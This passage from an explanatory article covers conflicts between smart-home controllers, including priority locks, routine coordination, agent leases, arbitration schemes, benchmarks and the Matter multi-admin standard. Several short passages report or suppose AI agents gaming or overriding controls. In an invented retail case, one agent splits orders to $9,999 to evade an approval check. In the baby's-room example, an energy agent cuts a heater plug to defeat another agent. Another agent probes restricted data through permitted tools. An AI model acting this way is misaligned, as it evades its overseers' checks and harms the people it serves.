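4. The coordinator compares priorities. The climate controller has priority 1 and the alarm has priority 2, so the coordinator refuses the command and the window stays shut.

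If the climate controller acts first, the window is already open and locked when the owner arms the alarm. The security product has higher priority, so it can take over the window, close it and lock its movement. The coordinator then refuses any request to reopen the window.

When two controllers have equal priority, the first one wins. In the doctoral thesis on this system, *An Online Environmental Approach to Service Interaction Management in Home Automation*, Wilson (2005) found that first come, first served was good enough for everything except safety services.

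The coordinator discards a refused command instead of making the controller wait. This helps prevent deadlock, in which two controllers each hold something the other needs. However, the coordinator doesn't notify a controller that loses a device to a higher priority, so a climate app could show a window as open after the alarm had closed it. Wilson avoided such notifications because vendors could not be relied on to design their products for the coordinator.

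### How the locks performed

Wilson and colleagues tested eight conflicts, and the coordinator avoided seven.

| Services involved | Conflict | Avoided |
|---|---|---|
| Climate | Heater and air conditioner run together | Yes |
| Climate | Air conditioner runs with a window open | Yes |
| Climate | Heating and cooling keep triggering each other | No |
| Security | Simulated occupancy sets off the alarm | Yes |
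| Climate and security | Fan sets off the alarm | Yes |
| Security and entertainment | Both need the video recorder | Yes |
| Power saving and security | Power saver turns off sensors | Yes |
| Power saving and climate | Power saver turns off the heater and pipes freeze | Yes |

Four of these conflicts were between different services, and the coordinator avoided all four. The researchers wrote the services themselves, so the tests show that the locks work, but not how well the locks would work with commercial products.

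The coordinator added less than one second to a command. In a separate measurement in the thesis, a lamp took 1.5 seconds to turn on without the coordinator and 2.7 seconds with it, partly because the coordinator had to query a database over the network. Many people would notice that delay with a lamp, though few would with a heater. Wilson suggested storing the results of earlier queries to shorten the delay.

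The thesis extended the tests to eleven scenarios, including two in which devices should be allowed to work together. The coordinator correctly let two heaters warm a room, and let a blind close while the air conditioner was running. It failed in two scenarios. One was the loop between heating and cooling. In the other, it blocked a humidifier from starting while a heater was on, although a household may well want both in winter. The heater had locked humidity as decrease-only because warming a room dries the air.

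Wilson proposed marking the drying as a side effect, so that it would not stop another device from raising the humidity. A side effect would still be forbidden if it affected a variable locked as not shared, so a window could not open in front of an armed alarm. The idea was still untested when Wilson finished the thesis.

Locks also protect only what a controller has claimed. In the case of the vacuum that unlocked the front door, no alarm was armed, so no controller would have held a lock on movement and the coordinator would have let the vacuum start.

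### Breaking a loop

The coordinator did not detect the loop because it releases a lock when a device switches off. Suppose a heater starts below 20 °C and stops at 25 °C, an air conditioner starts at 24 °C and stops at 19 °C, and both controllers repeat their requests until the coordinator accepts them. When the heater stops at 25 °C, the coordinator releases the lock and accepts the air conditioner's request. The air conditioner then cools the room to 19 °C, and the heater starts again.

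| Room | Request | Existing lock on temperature | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 °C | Start heater | None | Accept |
| 24 °C | Start air conditioner | Increase only | Refuse |
| 25 °C | Stop heater | Increase only | Accept and release lock |
| 25 °C | Start air conditioner | None | Accept |
| Just below 20 °C | Start heater | Decrease only | Refuse |
| 19 °C | Stop air conditioner | Decrease only | Accept and release lock |
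| 19 °C | Start heater | None | Accept |

Every decision follows the locking rules, but the room returns to its starting state. The locks do stop the two devices from running at the same time. In the earlier loop between a heater and a window, the locks would cut the heater's running time from 60 minutes an hour to 40, but the window would still open and close every hour.

A gap between set points removes the cause of the conflict, as it did for the heater and the window. If the heater and the air conditioner both stop at 22 °C, neither can start the other.

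The gap between the temperature at which the heater stops and the temperature at which the air conditioner starts has to allow for leftover heat and for differences between thermometers. If a radiator warms the room by another 0.5 °C after it switches off, and the two vendors' thermometers differ by 1 °C, the gap must be more than 1.5 °C. Wilson's coordinator could not check this because it took into account only whether devices were on or off, so the household or the vendors would have to set the gap.

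**Minimum on and off times** work even if the coordinator doesn't have the set points. For example, the coordinator could keep the heater's lock on temperature for 30 minutes after the heater stops. If the room loses 1 °C every 20 minutes, it will cool from 25 °C to 23.5 °C in that time, which is too cool to trigger the air conditioner. If the room stays warm, the air conditioner starts half an hour late and the loop continues more slowly. A minimum on time also limits how often a device can switch, though it may heat or cool the room too much. Neither limit should apply to emergency commands.

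**Counting reversals** catches loops that the other two methods miss. A coordinator that handles both devices' commands can count how many times control of the temperature passes between heating and cooling. A similar count stopped forwarding loops in the telephone network.

If the heater warms the room by 0.1 °C a minute and the air conditioner cools it by 0.2 °C a minute, each cycle in the table takes 90 minutes and the home switches between heating and cooling 32 times a day. A home that needs heating on spring mornings and cooling in the afternoons switches twice a day. A limit of four switches in six hours would stop the loop after three hours without affecting the spring routine. The coordinator could then block the air conditioner and notify the household, while leaving the heating available to protect the pipes.

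### Routines that overlap or fail halfway

Many automations send several commands in sequence, so refusing one of them can leave a job half done. Ahsan, Yang and colleagues (2020) call such a sequence a routine in *Home, SafeHome*. In their example, a routine that runs at 11 pm every Monday opens the garage, sends a robotic trash can out to the driveway and closes the garage. If the owner goes to bed at about the same time, a goodnight routine turns off the outside lights, locks the doors and closes the garage, possibly while the trash can is on its way out.

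The researchers produced a simpler version of the problem with real TP-Link devices. They started a routine to turn all the lights on and, shortly afterwards, another to turn them all off. Sometimes some lights ended up on and others off.

SafeHome is a coordinator that runs on a hub in the home. It ensures that the final state of the home matches what would have happened if the routines had run one after another. On Monday night, the trash can would be in the driveway, with the garage closed and the doors locked. Residents can choose how strictly SafeHome separates routines:

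- It can run only one routine at a time. This suits a home whose power supply can't handle a dishwasher and a dryer together, but every other routine then has to wait 40 minutes for the dishwasher.
- It can run routines together if they don't share any devices.
- It can also let routines that share devices overlap, as long as the final state is correct. If two people each start a routine that makes coffee for four minutes and then pancakes for five, the second coffee can brew while the first pancakes cook. Both breakfasts are ready in 14 minutes instead of 18.

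In SafeHome, a routine locks all the devices it needs before it starts. If one is unavailable, the routine releases the others and tries again. While it is running, it can lend another routine a device that it hasn't used yet or has finished with. The loan has a time limit, normally 10% longer than the borrower is expected to need. If the borrower exceeds the limit, SafeHome takes the device back and cancels the borrower's routine. A long command, such as running a sprinkler for 15 minutes, keeps its device locked throughout.

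SafeHome also handles failures. In a routine that closes a window and then starts the air conditioner, a jammed window should prevent the air conditioner from starting. Residents mark each command as "must" or "best-effort". When they leave for work, for example, the door must lock even if a lamp doesn't respond. If a "must" command fails, SafeHome cancels the routine, reverses the commands it has already carried out and informs the resident. It can't undo watering the garden, so it just turns the sprinkler off.

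Reversing a command can cause another conflict. If the air conditioner fails after the window has closed, SafeHome reopens the window. If the owner has armed the alarm in the meantime, the window's movement could set off the alarm, because SafeHome locks devices but not environmental variables. For the same reason, SafeHome could allow a heater and an air conditioner to run together.

A coordinator also has to detect when a window has finished closing, which happens some time after the window receives the command. *RASC* (2026) describes a system, integrated with Home Assistant, that reports when a device receives a command, starts the action and completes it. The hub can use these reports to time the next command.

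Ahsan and colleagues tested SafeHome mostly in emulation, using scenarios based on records from three homes and on published automations. In one busy-morning scenario, four people started 29 routines involving 31 devices in 25 minutes. With overlapping routines, SafeHome was about as fast as current systems, which run commands as they arrive, and 16 times faster, by median completion time, than running one routine at a time. The paper's figure of "up to 23% slower" than current practice comes from a simulated factory with 50 workers, so the slowdown in a home is probably smaller.

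If one routine turns all the lights on and another turns them all off, SafeHome accepts either result as long as every light ends up in the same state. It doesn't determine which result the household wants, so someone still has to decide which routine should take precedence.

### Leases tied to the state of the home

*HearthNet* (Zhan, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses language-model agents to make that choice. A root agent receives the resident's requests and divides the work between two managers. One manager controls devices through Home Assistant, and the other operates vendors' apps on an Android phone. A fourth agent, the librarian, records events in Git, a tool programmers use to keep every version of a set of files.

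A manager can propose a command but needs a lease from the root agent to carry it out. The lease names the manager, the device, the permitted action and any limits, such as a maximum brightness. It also contains an expiry time, a reason, and identifiers for the policy and the recorded state of the home that the root agent used to decide. The software that operates the device rejects a command if its lease is missing, has expired, doesn't cover the action or refers to an outdated state.

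In the conflict demonstration, a resident says they are working from home, and the agents set the lights accordingly. A scheduled evening routine then tries to dim the lights to 20%. The root agent checks the record, finds that the resident explicitly asked for the current setting, and leaves the lights unchanged. A fixed list of device priorities could not resolve this conflict, because both commands come from the same manager and involve the same lights.

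In another demonstration, a manager restarts and then repeats a command from before the restart. The root agent refuses the command because the state of the home has changed since it issued the lease. The manager has to read the latest state and request a new lease. This prevents a delayed command from undoing a more recent decision.

The system resolved all five conflicts in the tests and refused all five outdated commands. It completed four of five coordination tasks and failed the other because the phone agent mistook one app icon for another. The median time for a coordination task was 8 seconds, almost all of it spent waiting for language models. That delay is acceptable for heating but too long for turning on a hallway light. Checking a lease took less than a hundredth of a millisecond in 95% of cases.

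Five successes are not strong evidence of reliability. A system that resolved only 55% of conflicts would have about a 5% chance of resolving all five. The tests also used a single setup with four agents and about ten devices. In a larger home, the recorded state would change more often, so managers might have to request new leases more often.

The devices came from several companies, including Philips Hue, JBL and LG, but the researchers set up all the agents to answer to one root agent. The tests therefore don't show that rival vendors would let another company's agent decide what their products may do. Zhan and colleagues also assume that agents may crash but are honest, so the experiments didn't test how the root agent would handle a vendor's agent that described every request as urgent.

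### Arbitration in four stages

Rangila, Siriweera and colleagues (2026), in *S5-SHB Agent*, combine a language model with fixed rules. Their simulated home has separate agents for safety, health, security, privacy, energy, climate and maintenance, along with three others for tasks such as arbitration. When two agents send different commands to the same device, the system goes through up to four stages:

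1. If one of the commands comes from the safety agent, that command wins.
2. Otherwise, a language model chooses, taking into account the state of the home and the resident's preferences.
3. If the language model fails to respond, the system gives each agent a score based on its record and its priority.
4. If scoring fails too, the agent with the higher priority wins.

The score in the third stage is 0.6 × *a* × (1 − 0.5*c*) + 0.4 × *p*, where *a* is the share of the agent's past decisions that the system accepted, *c* is the share that caused conflicts, and *p* is its priority. For example, if the energy agent has a priority of 0.6, an acceptance rate of 0.9 and a conflict rate of 0.4, it scores 0.67. If the climate agent has a lower priority of 0.5 but an acceptance rate of 0.95 and a conflict rate of 0.1, it scores 0.74 and wins.

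This formula gives more weight to agents that rarely disagree with others, which isn't always desirable. A privacy agent that objected every evening to a camera in the living room would build up a high conflict rate, and its objections would count for less even if the resident agreed with them.

Residents can adjust some priorities with two sliders, one between comfort and energy saving and the other between security and privacy. Nine other settings, including the safety thresholds, are locked. The safety agent is itself a language model and can make mistakes, which the first stage prevents any other agent from correcting. For smoke, gas and floods, the system relies on simpler rules in the device layer that act without waiting for any agent. This is sensible, since the agents run only every 20 seconds.

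Rangila and colleagues tested the system with 16 simulated devices. They report that it accepted 99–100% of the agents' decisions and resolved every conflict. But the last stage always produces a winner, so resolving every conflict is weak evidence that the choices were good. The paper doesn't report how many conflicts occurred, which stage settled them or whether a resident would have agreed with the results.

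### Compromise instead of a winner

A coordinator can resolve some conflicts without rejecting either command. *Runtime Resolution of Feature Interactions through Adaptive Requirement Weakening* (2023) proposes relaxing conflicting requirements only as much as necessary. Each requirement includes limits on how far its values and times can change. For example, a heating controller might aim for 21 °C by seven but accept 20 °C or a half-hour delay. If a battery needs power at the same time, the coordinator could use that flexibility to serve both.

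Controllers can also negotiate. In *Agentic Workflows for Resolving Conflict Over Shared Resources*, Poudel, Ramachandran and colleagues (2026) simulated a power network in which two agents disagreed over diesel generators and batteries because one tried to cut costs and the other tried to keep energy in reserve. The researchers compared direct negotiation, a mediator agent, and a fixed procedure that averages the requests and gives more weight to an agent that compromises.

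In one trial, the agents agreed after five rounds when they negotiated directly and after nine when they used the mediator. With the fixed procedure, they had not agreed after ten rounds because one wanted to charge the batteries and the other wanted to discharge them. The procedure then imposed its final average. Across 20 trials, the three methods produced similar average results. Agents could also keep their objectives private, which should appeal to competing vendors.

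Averaging works for a battery's power but not for a front door, which has to be locked or unlocked. Negotiation also takes time and requires each vendor's agent to take part, whereas Wilson and colleagues could apply their locking scheme to products that were not designed to work with the coordinator.

### One coordinator or several

Wilson's system, SafeHome, HearthNet and S5-SHB all rely on one coordinator. This keeps decisions consistent, because two coordinators working separately could let a heater and an air conditioner run in the same room. It also gives the household a single log of which commands the coordinator refused and why. HearthNet recorded all 153 events in its tests, so an owner could trace a conflict without combining histories from several apps.

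The disadvantage is that the household depends on the company that supplies the coordinator. The household's priorities, device records and history may be hard to move to another product. The company may also have its own interests. An energy supplier, for instance, could give its own charging schedule priority over another vendor's heating.

A coordinator is also a single point of failure. If devices refuse every command without its permission, a fault in the coordinator could stop all the apps in the house from working. If devices accept commands anyway, the conflicts return. The best choice depends on the device. A lamp should probably keep accepting commands, while an oven should not start without permission. SafeHome runs on a local hub, so it can keep working without the internet. HearthNet uses language models hosted by outside companies, so it could not use them to decide on new leases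 during an outage. S5-SHB has fallback rules that adjust the temperature if it goes above 30 °C or below 16 °C.

The hardest question is who sets the priorities. Wilson and colleagues expected service providers or users to do it, but every provider has a reason to rank its own product highly. Even a careful ranking can be too crude. In the thesis, the alarm and the feature that simulates occupancy belong to the same security service and have the same priority. Keeping a blind closed to make the house look occupied therefore takes precedence over opening it to let sunlight warm the rooms, just as the alarm would during a real burglary.

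Safety services can conflict as well. Wilson considers a carbon monoxide detector that opens a window while the burglar alarm is armed. In the test, the detector had the higher priority, so the window opened. This makes an empty house less secure but could protect any pets inside. Wilson leaves the choice of priority to the owner, who would have to make it before an emergency.

*Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops* (2026), a survey of automated control in telecommunications networks, lists the same question as an open research problem, especially when controllers have goals that can't be compared or are equally critical. It recommends considering a decision's possible impact, whether it can be reversed and how much time is available. In a home, this would mean prioritizing individual commands rather than vendors. The effects of unlocking the front door can be harder to undo than those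 of turning off a lamp, because a burglar could enter before anyone locks the door again.

Software could suggest priorities and leave the final decision to the household. SHACR, the program by Marghalani and colleagues, can propose changing a rule's priority as one of its repairs.

A household could also divide the work between coordinators, with one responsible for temperature and another for movement and door locks. Opening a window would then require permission from both. If either refused, the other would have to release its hold on the window immediately, as SafeHome does when a routine can't get all its devices. Otherwise, two commands could each hold one permission while waiting for the one the other held. Dividing the work would reduce dependence on one company. However, the coordinators would need the same names for rooms and an agreed way to settle disagreements, and the household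 would still have to decide whether security matters more than fresh air.

### Commands that bypass the coordinator

All these methods depend on commands passing through the coordinator, and in a home with several vendors, many commands don't. A person can press a switch, a manufacturer's server can contact its device directly, and one device can control another. Wilson knew of no way to intercept such commands in X10, an older system that sends signals over a home's electrical wiring. HearthNet has a similar gap because it checks leases in the software that its managers use to operate devices, and the manufacturer's own app can bypass that software.

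When someone uses a switch by hand, Wilson's coordinator accepts the change, even if it causes a conflict, and updates its record. The coordinator can't prevent a change that has already happened, and most people would want a light switch to work this way anyway.

A command from another company's server is harder to handle. If the coordinator accepts it, any vendor can bypass the household's priorities by sending commands directly. If the coordinator reverses it, the other platform may send it again. A Matter device follows the last command it receives, so the two could keep switching a lamp on and off. The coordinator should therefore count its own corrections too. After two or three, it should stop and tell the household which device keeps changing, so that someone can find the other controller and turn off its rule.

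## What changes when the controllers are language-model agents

A language-model agent may have no rule that someone could turn off to stop a conflict. It may have only an instruction, such as "keep the baby's room comfortable", and decide its commands afresh each time it checks the home. It might turn up the heating one evening and close a window the next.

### From a rule to a goal

A fixed rule fails when something blocks it, but a language-model agent can look for another way to reach its goal, which may interfere with another agent. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) gives an invented example from a retail company, where one agent has to keep products in stock and another has to limit the money tied up in stock. The stock agent orders more, so the cash agent delays the orders. The stock agent then marks every order as critical, and the cash agent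 starts requiring the finance chief's approval for orders above $10,000. The stock agent responds by splitting its orders into purchases of $9,999. Both agents meet their targets, but the company loses its bulk discounts.

An agent may also respond differently to the same request. Poudel and colleagues had agents negotiate over batteries and generators. They repeated the same hour 20 times and got varying results because a language model's output is not deterministic. This variation makes it harder to find the cause of a conflict by pausing one controller and seeing whether the conflict stops. If a conflict occurs at random on one evening in three, there is about a 30% chance of three quiet evenings in a row (2/3 × 2/3 × 2/3), even if the paused controller did not cause the conflict.

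If an agent writes an automation to keep a bedroom warm while a child has a cold, the automation will keep running after the child recovers. Disconnecting the agent doesn't delete the automation, so the owner also has to look for automations the agent left behind.

Agents can also be slow, and the home may change before they act. *SimuHome* (Seo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.1 took an average of 79 seconds to carry out an explicit request to control devices. In that time, somebody could come home and open a window. *Position* (2026), a paper on agents that share an environment, argues that an action chosen from an earlier observation should still be valid when the agent carries it out.

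One agent can also reach many vendors' devices through a common interface such as MCP, a standard way for a model to use outside tools. Two agents with access to the same 20 devices can interfere with each other in many more ways than a thermostat and a window controller, which have no devices in common.

### A comfortable room and a cheaper evening

In a hypothetical example, one parent asks a voice assistant to keep the baby's room comfortable, and the assistant chooses 20 °C. The other parent asks another vendor's energy agent to cut the evening bill. Electricity costs 40p per kWh from 18:00 to 22:00 and 15p afterwards.

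The room has a 1.5 kW electric heater with a thermostat and a smart plug. The room cools by 1 °C every 30 minutes when the heater is off and warms by 1 °C every 15 minutes when it is on. The energy agent checks the home on the hour and the assistant checks it at half past.

| Time | Room | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 18:00 | 20 °C | Energy agent finds the heater using expensive power and lowers the set point to 16 °C |
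| 18:30 | 19 °C | Assistant raises the set point to 20 °C |
| 19:00 | 20 °C | Energy agent lowers it to 16 °C again |
| 19:30 | 19 °C | Assistant raises it to 20 °C and writes an automation that reverses any reduction |
| 20:00 | 20 °C | Energy agent lowers it, the automation restores it, and the agent switches off the plug until 22:00 |
| 20:30 | 19 °C | Assistant finds the set point at 20 °C and does nothing |
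| 22:00 | 16 °C | Plug switches back on |

Until 20:00, the energy agent saves nothing. Holding the room at 20 °C uses 0.5 kWh an hour, because the heater runs a third of the time. In each disputed hour, the heater is off for 30 minutes, runs at full power for 15 minutes (0.375 kWh) and then holds the temperature for 15 (0.125 kWh), also using 0.5 kWh in total. A real room would lose slightly less heat while cooler, so there might be a small saving.

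Switching off the plug cuts electricity use by 1 kWh before ten o'clock, but the heater then uses an extra 1 kWh to warm the room again. The family saves 25p, and the baby's room falls to 16 °C.

Either agent could have stopped this by noticing facts available to it. At 18:30, the assistant finds a set point of 16 °C that it did not choose, so another person or controller must have changed it. By 19:30 it has happened again, and both changes came on the hour, when electricity was expensive. At 20:30, the thermostat is calling for heat, but the plug reports no power and the room is getting colder. The assistant misses this because it checks only the temperature and the set point.

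The energy agent could notice at 19:00 that the heater is running again and that consumption hasn't fallen in the last hour. The heater's name, "baby's room", gives the agent another reason to ask someone before letting the room get cold.

An agent could not infer the other's instruction from any of these facts, so it would have to learn it from the family or the other agent. *EcoNet* (2025) simulates a similar pair, a thermostat agent that tries to keep a room warm and a battery agent that tries to keep energy costs low. The thermostat agent sends the battery agent the expected energy use of its plan, which the battery agent includes in its estimate of the total cost. Neither agent is a language model, and the same researchers designed both. But in the baby's room, even a message this short would let the energy agent expect the heater to use 0.5 kWh an hour and look for savings elsewhere,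 such as by running the tumble dryer after ten.

### The same goal or different goals

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, distinguishes two ways in which agents fail to cooperate. In miscoordination, the agents have the same goal but their actions don't fit together. The report uses "conflict" more narrowly than a household would, to mean that the agents have different goals that partly overlap. Its discussion of cooperation failures leaves out completely opposed goals, because one agent can then gain only at the other's expense.

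Two battery controllers miscoordinate when they both aim for zero power at the grid connection and overcorrect. The agents in the baby's room have different but overlapping goals, since running the dryer later would satisfy both parents.

An experiment in the 2025 report shows how agents that each work well alone can fail to coordinate. Researchers trained one copy of GPT-3.5 to pull over to the right for an emergency vehicle, following American practice, and another to pull over to the left, following Indian practice. Together they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without this training. Home assistants from two vendors could fail similarly if one cools rooms by opening the windows and the other by closing them and turning on the air conditioning.

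The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Agents with the same goal can coordinate by communicating or adopting a convention, and Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become less common as models improve. They warn that when goals differ, more capable agents may produce worse outcomes; a more capable energy agent, for example, might have switched off the plug at 18:00.

Making each agent loyal to its own customer does not solve this either. An agent acting for a parent and another acting for an electricity supplier can both do their jobs perfectly and keep undoing each other's work, so someone still has to decide which goal takes priority.

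### What the smart-home benchmarks measure

Three benchmarks from 2025 and 2026 test how well language models operate a simulated home. None of them includes a second independent agent.

| Benchmark | Size | Models | Strong result | Weak result | Second agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HomeBench | Over 170,000 requests in 100 homes | 13 | 84% on possible requests for one device | 38% on requests that mix possible and impossible actions | No |
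| SimuHome | 600 episodes | 18 | 86% on explicit device control | 56% on making several devices finish on time | No |
| SMH-Bench | 1,100 tasks in homes with up to 135 devices | 13 | 94% on simple control | 64% on writing automations | No |

The figures come from the model with the best overall results on each benchmark, which was OpenAI's o3-mini for HomeBench, GPT-5.1 for SimuHome and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro for SMH-Bench. Newer models would probably do better.

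*HomeBench* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) gave each model a list of devices with their states and functions, and asked for the exact commands to carry out a request. Some requests named a device or function that did not exist, and the model had to report an error. The 38% for mixed requests is low partly because a model had to get every action right. These requests averaged 6.2 actions, and o3-mini's F1 score for individual actions was 86%. If a model gets each action right 86% of the time, it gets all of them right about 39% of the time (0.86 to the power of 6.2). A household could therefore often find that a long request was carried out almost completely, but with some errors.

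The study left out differences between brands, which the researchers thought users could usually handle by renaming devices. Renaming may be enough to direct a command to the right lamp, but it doesn't account for each brand's software, which can send its own commands.

SimuHome is closer to a real home because running a device gradually changes the temperature, humidity, light or air quality. Its device controls follow the Matter standard. In one kind of task, the model has to schedule a dishwasher to finish at the same time as a washing machine. Seo and colleagues attribute part of the difficulty to missing feedback. If a direct command is invalid, the model gets an error message and can try again. The scheduling tool confirms only that it has saved the plan, and the model isn't notified if a command fails later.

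The researchers suggest extending the simulator to add up the power that all devices draw and shut them down when the total exceeds a limit. Researchers could then test for the overload caused when a car, a battery and a heat pump all draw power in the cheapest hour, although one agent would still control all three.

*SMH-Bench* (2026) shows that larger homes are harder for language models. Given a summary of the home in advance, Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded 95% of the time in simple homes and 84% in the most complex. On automation tasks, it succeeded 71% of the time with the summary and 64% when it had to look up the details itself. The benchmark also checks that devices unrelated to a request stay unchanged, which could detect an agent that switched off the wrong plug but not one that changed the right thermostat and defeated another agent's goal.

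The agents in the baby's room could do well on all three benchmarks, since both operate the devices correctly. Hammond and colleagues pointed out in 2025 that developers build and test AI systems in isolation, although these systems will soon interact. Research on energy use in buildings has a similar gap. *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (2026) notes that this research mostly models controllers with a shared objective or a predefined market and rarely considers agents that represent people with conflicting interests.

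### Auditing and repairing automations

Agents could also help when something goes wrong. In *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents*, Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez (2026) tested how well models respond to failures in a home. They used Claude Opus 4.7 to write 50 cases and checked each one by hand. The ten categories include power cuts, cloud outages, sensors that disagree and automations that stop halfway, but none is a clash between two controllers.

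Six models were tested on 25 of the cases. Each model answered once without special preparation, answered once with optimised instructions, and worked as an agent that acts, observes the result and tries again. There were two kinds of agent, ReAct and Reflexion, and Reflexion also reviews its own mistakes. F1 scores ranged from 33% to 49%.

Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez found that every method did poorly. Averaged over the six models, a single unprepared answer scored 43.4%, ReAct 43.5% and Reflexion 42.3%. Their conclusion that agents generally did as well as or better than single answers is less reliable. The averages were close and the margins of error for individual scores were between 5 and 10 percentage points, so there is little evidence that agents were better.

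Four of the six models did much better on HomeBench's mixed requests, with F1 scores of up to 90%. These scores can't be compared with the 38% success rate from 2025, because F1 gives credit for partly correct answers. The F1 score of o3-mini was already 86% that year.

Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez also connected an agent to a Home Assistant system with real and dummy devices, where it switched lights and wrote working automations. The owner could revoke the agent's access token at any time, which would also be a convenient way to pause an agent while tracing a conflict. When the researchers asked for information from a restricted part of the system, the agent tried unsuccessfully to get it with the tools it was allowed to use. This attempt resembles the energy agent's switch from the thermostat to the plug.

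Models seem better at repairing a fault than at finding it. Seo and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 to review its own schedules before and after they ran. It recovered from at most 18.5% of failures when a task depended on another device finishing, and from none when several devices had to finish together. When the model received an immediate error message for its failed commands, it recovered from 55–67%. In the baby's room, a message such as "another controller changed your set point at 19:00" might therefore help more than a general instruction to check for problems.

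Extra information, in this case the graph, also helped the model that Marghalani and colleagues tested to audit existing rules. But that test covered written rules, so it doesn't show whether a model could predict conflicts from two agents' instructions. A model that read both parents' requests might well predict a dispute over the heater, but predicting that one agent would use the plug would be harder.

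### Experiments with more than one agent

The power-network study by Poudel and colleagues most closely resembles the baby's room case. Its cost agent and its reserve agent both ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, with separate instructions. In the simulated evening hour, the cost agent's best plan was to discharge the batteries at 337.5 kW and run the diesel generators at 600 kW, while the reserve agent's best plan was to charge the batteries at the same rate and leave the generators off.

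In one direct negotiation, the agents agreed to leave the generators off and discharge the batteries at 235 kW. Each agent's outcome was scored from 0 to 1, with 1 as the best it could achieve. Over 20 trials, direct negotiation averaged 0.67 for the cost agent and 0.60 for the reserve agent, compared with 0.50 each for splitting the difference. With a mediator, results were more consistent and fairer, but the cost agent's average fell to 0.51.

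This shows that agents with different goals can find a better compromise than the midpoint. But these agents could exchange offers and were told to be flexible. The cost agent was also warned that it would not be considered in future if there was no agreement within ten rounds. Agents from two vendors in a home may have no way to exchange offers and no such instructions. The study also covered only one simulated hour, so neither agent could undo the agreement later.

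Agents can fail even when they have identical instructions. *DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) used a classic puzzle in which five diners share five forks and each needs two to eat. If everyone picks up the fork on their left, nobody can eat, and the group is deadlocked. Each diner was a copy of the same model, and all five acted at once. GPT-5.2 reached a deadlock in 25% of trials and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 90%, compared with 13% for random choices.

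One round of messages before each move made little difference to Gemini, which still deadlocked in 87% of trials. With three rounds, there were no deadlocks in 20 trials, and a fixed rule about which fork to take first worked equally well. Taking turns also solved the problem for GPT-5.2 and Gemini, but Claude Opus 4.5 still got stuck in 60% of trials because it waited too often. This suggests that a message channel alone may not be enough for agents in a home, and that a simple convention can work as well as several rounds of messages.

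*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu et al., 2026) gave two agents different features to add to the same software. The features were compatible but often required changes to the same code. Agents based on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in 25% of the 652 tasks, about half the rate of one agent adding both features. The agents could message each other at any time, which reduced overlapping edits but did not improve the success rate. Some agents broke promises or misjudged what their partner was doing.

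Like agents in a home, each of these agents received only its own task, but it also had a partner it could message. An energy agent in a home may see no sign of the assistant except a set point that keeps changing. *CoAgent* (2026) cites an audit of more than 200 records of agents working together. The audit attributed over a third of failures to misalignment between agents, including cases in which agents acted on the same resource unaware of each other.

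HearthNet, by Zhan and colleagues, and S5-SHB, by Rangila and colleagues, each have several language-model agents in one home, but in each system one team designed all the agents. None of these experiments tested how independently designed agents would behave together in a home.

### What an agent can do that a rule cannot

A language-model agent can ask the resident questions. In SMH-Bench, Claude Sonnet 4.6 handled 61% of vague requests correctly when it worked from a summary of the home, and 91% when it could look up details and ask for clarification step by step. In the baby's room, the energy agent could have asked, "May I let the room fall to 16 °C to save 25p?" The parents would almost certainly have said no, which would have ended the conflict at 18:00.

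Agents can also recognise that a request makes no sense. In SimuHome, GPT-5.1 correctly handled all 50 requests with contradictory times, such as one to turn on a light "five minutes later at 6:05" when it wasn't six o'clock. A simple timer would have accepted whichever time the user entered. The model correctly handled only 44% of requests with deadlines that several devices could not meet.

An agent can also explain its decisions. The agents in the power-network study gave reasons with their offers, and a similar explanation could help a family learn that an agent turned down the heating to save money. But an explanation can be wrong if the agent's information is wrong or incomplete. At 20:30, the assistant hasn't checked the plug, so it might wrongly tell the parents that the heater is warming the baby's room.

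A fixed rule will open and close a window 48 times a day without signaling a problem. An agent with access to the window's history could notice the pattern and stop, but GPT-4.1's poor results when reviewing its own schedules suggest that vendors shouldn't rely on an agent to do this unprompted. A hub could instead count reversals. In a heating loop, for example, it could send both agents the history and tell them to leave the heater alone until a parent answers.

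## What device standards and agent protocols settle

A hub can get two agents to leave a heater alone only if both can receive and understand its message and have a reason to obey it. Competing companies usually arrange this through a standard, a published set of rules that any of them can build into a product.

A standard may provide connection, shared meaning, permission and a way to settle conflicting aims. In the baby's room, where a voice assistant was aiming for 20 °C and an energy agent for 16 °C, the first three were in place. Both agents' commands reached the thermostat, the thermostat treated "20" as a heating target in degrees Celsius, and the household had allowed both agents to change the target. The agents still kept overriding each other all evening, because nothing determined which temperature the room should have.

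### Several platforms on one device

The Matter standard defines how household products of many kinds connect, what their messages mean and what has permission to control them. The Connectivity Standards Alliance released the first version in November 2022 for products such as lights, locks, thermostats and blinds. Later versions added vacuums, batteries, heat pumps and cameras.

Users set up a Matter device by pairing it with a controller, such as a hub or a phone app. CableLabs' *What Is Joint Fabric?* (2026), from the cable industry's research organisation, explains that the controller and its devices then communicate through a fabric, an encrypted network on top of the home's ordinary one. Multi-Admin lets a device belong to several fabrics at once, so Apple's, Google's and Amazon's platforms can all control the same thermostat.

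Every Matter device must support at least five fabrics, but Apple Home takes up two, according to matter-smarthome's *Matter 1.6*. So a thermostat connected to Apple Home, Google Home, Alexa and Home Assistant may have no room for another platform.

Multi-Admin doesn't rank these platforms. Meross, a device maker, tells customers in *What is the Matter Multi-admin feature?* that "the last command given applies". Matter's thermostat definitions, as reproduced for version 1.5.1 in the open-source implementation Matter.js, broadly confirm this. A platform changes the heating by writing a new set point, and the thermostat must return an error if the value is outside its limits. But the definition of the heating set point has no rule to protect a value that another platform has just written. The new value also cancels the active preset, a saved mode such as "away" or "asleep" with its own temperatures.

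Thermostats that can switch automatically between heating and cooling must also keep a minimum gap between the two set points. Suppose the gap is 2 °C, the heating set point is 20 °C and the cooling set point is 23 °C. One vendor's assistant raises the heating set point to 22 °C, so the thermostat moves the cooling set point to 24 °C. Another vendor's climate app then restores the cooling set point to 23 °C, and the thermostat lowers the heating set point to 21 °C. The thermostat has accepted both commands, and each has changed a value that the other vendor chose.

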